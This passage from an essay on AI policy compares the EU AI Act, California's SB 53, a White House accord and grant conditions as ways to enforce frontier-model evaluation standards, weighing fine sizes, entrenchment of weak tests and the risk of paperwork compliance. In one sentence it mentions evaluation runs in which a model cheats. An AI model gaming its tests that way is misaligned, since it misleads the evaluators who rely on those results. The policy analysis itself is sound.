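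The rule may be weaker for AI than for fish because the Agreement covers only goods. A customer who uses a model over the internet is arguably buying a service, and the WTO's rules on international standards are softer for services. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. Governments still worry about trade complaints, but a frontier developer can't count on the WTO to strike down a test it dislikes.

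### Law compared with funding

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House Accord | Funding condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Developers offering systemic-risk models in the EU | Large frontier developers | Six signatories | Recipients of the money |
| Speed | Adopted in 2024, enforceable from August 2026 | Passed in 2025, in force from 2026 | Immediate | The next call for proposals |
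| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and removal from the market | $1 million per violation | None | The grant and future grants |
| Risk of fixing a poor test in place | High once a harmonised standard exists | Low, because developers choose their own standards | Low | Limited, because the grant ends |

Reach is the law's main advantage. In the game with two developers, a government had to pay both of them more than one point to get them to adopt a strict standard. A fine worth more than one point has the same effect and costs the treasury nothing. It also applies to foreign developers, which a national grant programme usually misses. (A developer could respond by withholding its model from that market, but the EU is a large one to give up.)

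The size of the fine matters too. For a developer with revenue of $65 billion, 3% is $1.95 billion. If following a standard costs it $125 million in lost sales, the threat works when the chance of the full fine is above

$125 million / $1.95 billion = 6.4%

A Californian fine of $1 million could not do this even if it were certain. Nor could clawback of a $10 million grant.

Whether the chance in Europe is above 6.4% depends partly on politics. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission may reasonably hesitate to impose a larger fine over a disputed choice of harness.

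Funding conditions are quicker to write than laws and easier to abandon. NEDO could put a test method in its next call for proposals and drop it from the one after. A law takes years to pass, although officials can then change the standards under it without another parliamentary vote.

This flexibility is valuable because a bad test does more damage when it has legal force. If the EU cited a harmonised standard that required "a sufficient number of prompts", a developer that tried 100 could claim the presumption of conformity, and the Commission would have to argue that 100 wasn't sufficient. The developer would also have less reason to pay for a better test. In a grant's conditions, the same wording would affect only a few recipients for a few years.

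Paskov and colleagues warned in 2024 that rigid standards could be harmful in a field that changes fast. They proposed a standing taskforce of independent researchers, inside one of the EU's advisory bodies, to keep the methods current. The law would require evaluation, and the taskforce would revise the details. This arrangement seems better than writing a test into the law, though the taskforce would need to work much faster than a standards committee, and companies would want time to adapt after each change.

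### The paperwork objection

Critics of early regulation can argue that a duty to evaluate is worth little until people know how to evaluate well. On this view, companies will hire lawyers to write frameworks and auditors will check that the frameworks exist, but models will be no safer. The US government's GOSIP mandate supports this concern, since agencies could satisfy it by buying OSI software that they didn't use. Supporters of the AI Act share some of the concern. In an open letter that Uuk describes, signatories including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

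Supporters can reply that waiting is also risky, and that good methods won't appear on their own. *Trust but Verify* calls this an evidence dilemma, since acting early may entrench bad policy, while acting late leaves the risks in place. A disclosure law helps with both problems because it produces evidence. If every large developer had to publish how it scores runs in which the model cheats, a committee could see which rules were in use and compare their effects on the same results. Legal powers can also give testers access to models that developers would otherwise keep closed, and testers need that access to improve their methods.

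The reply is convincing for disclosure, incident reports and access, which are useful before anyone agrees on a test. It is weaker for audits and certificates, because these are treated as proof that the developer did enough. A clean audit against a vague framework could make things worse by reassuring customers and regulators who would otherwise have asked more questions.

Illinois will face this problem first. Its audits begin in 2028, about a year after December 2026. An SC 42 project can take 36 months, and Europe's harmonised standard may not arrive until 2030. The evaluation institutes work much faster, so they could plausibly write guidance for auditors in time. If they don't, the first auditors will probably use whatever the developers or their consortia have written.
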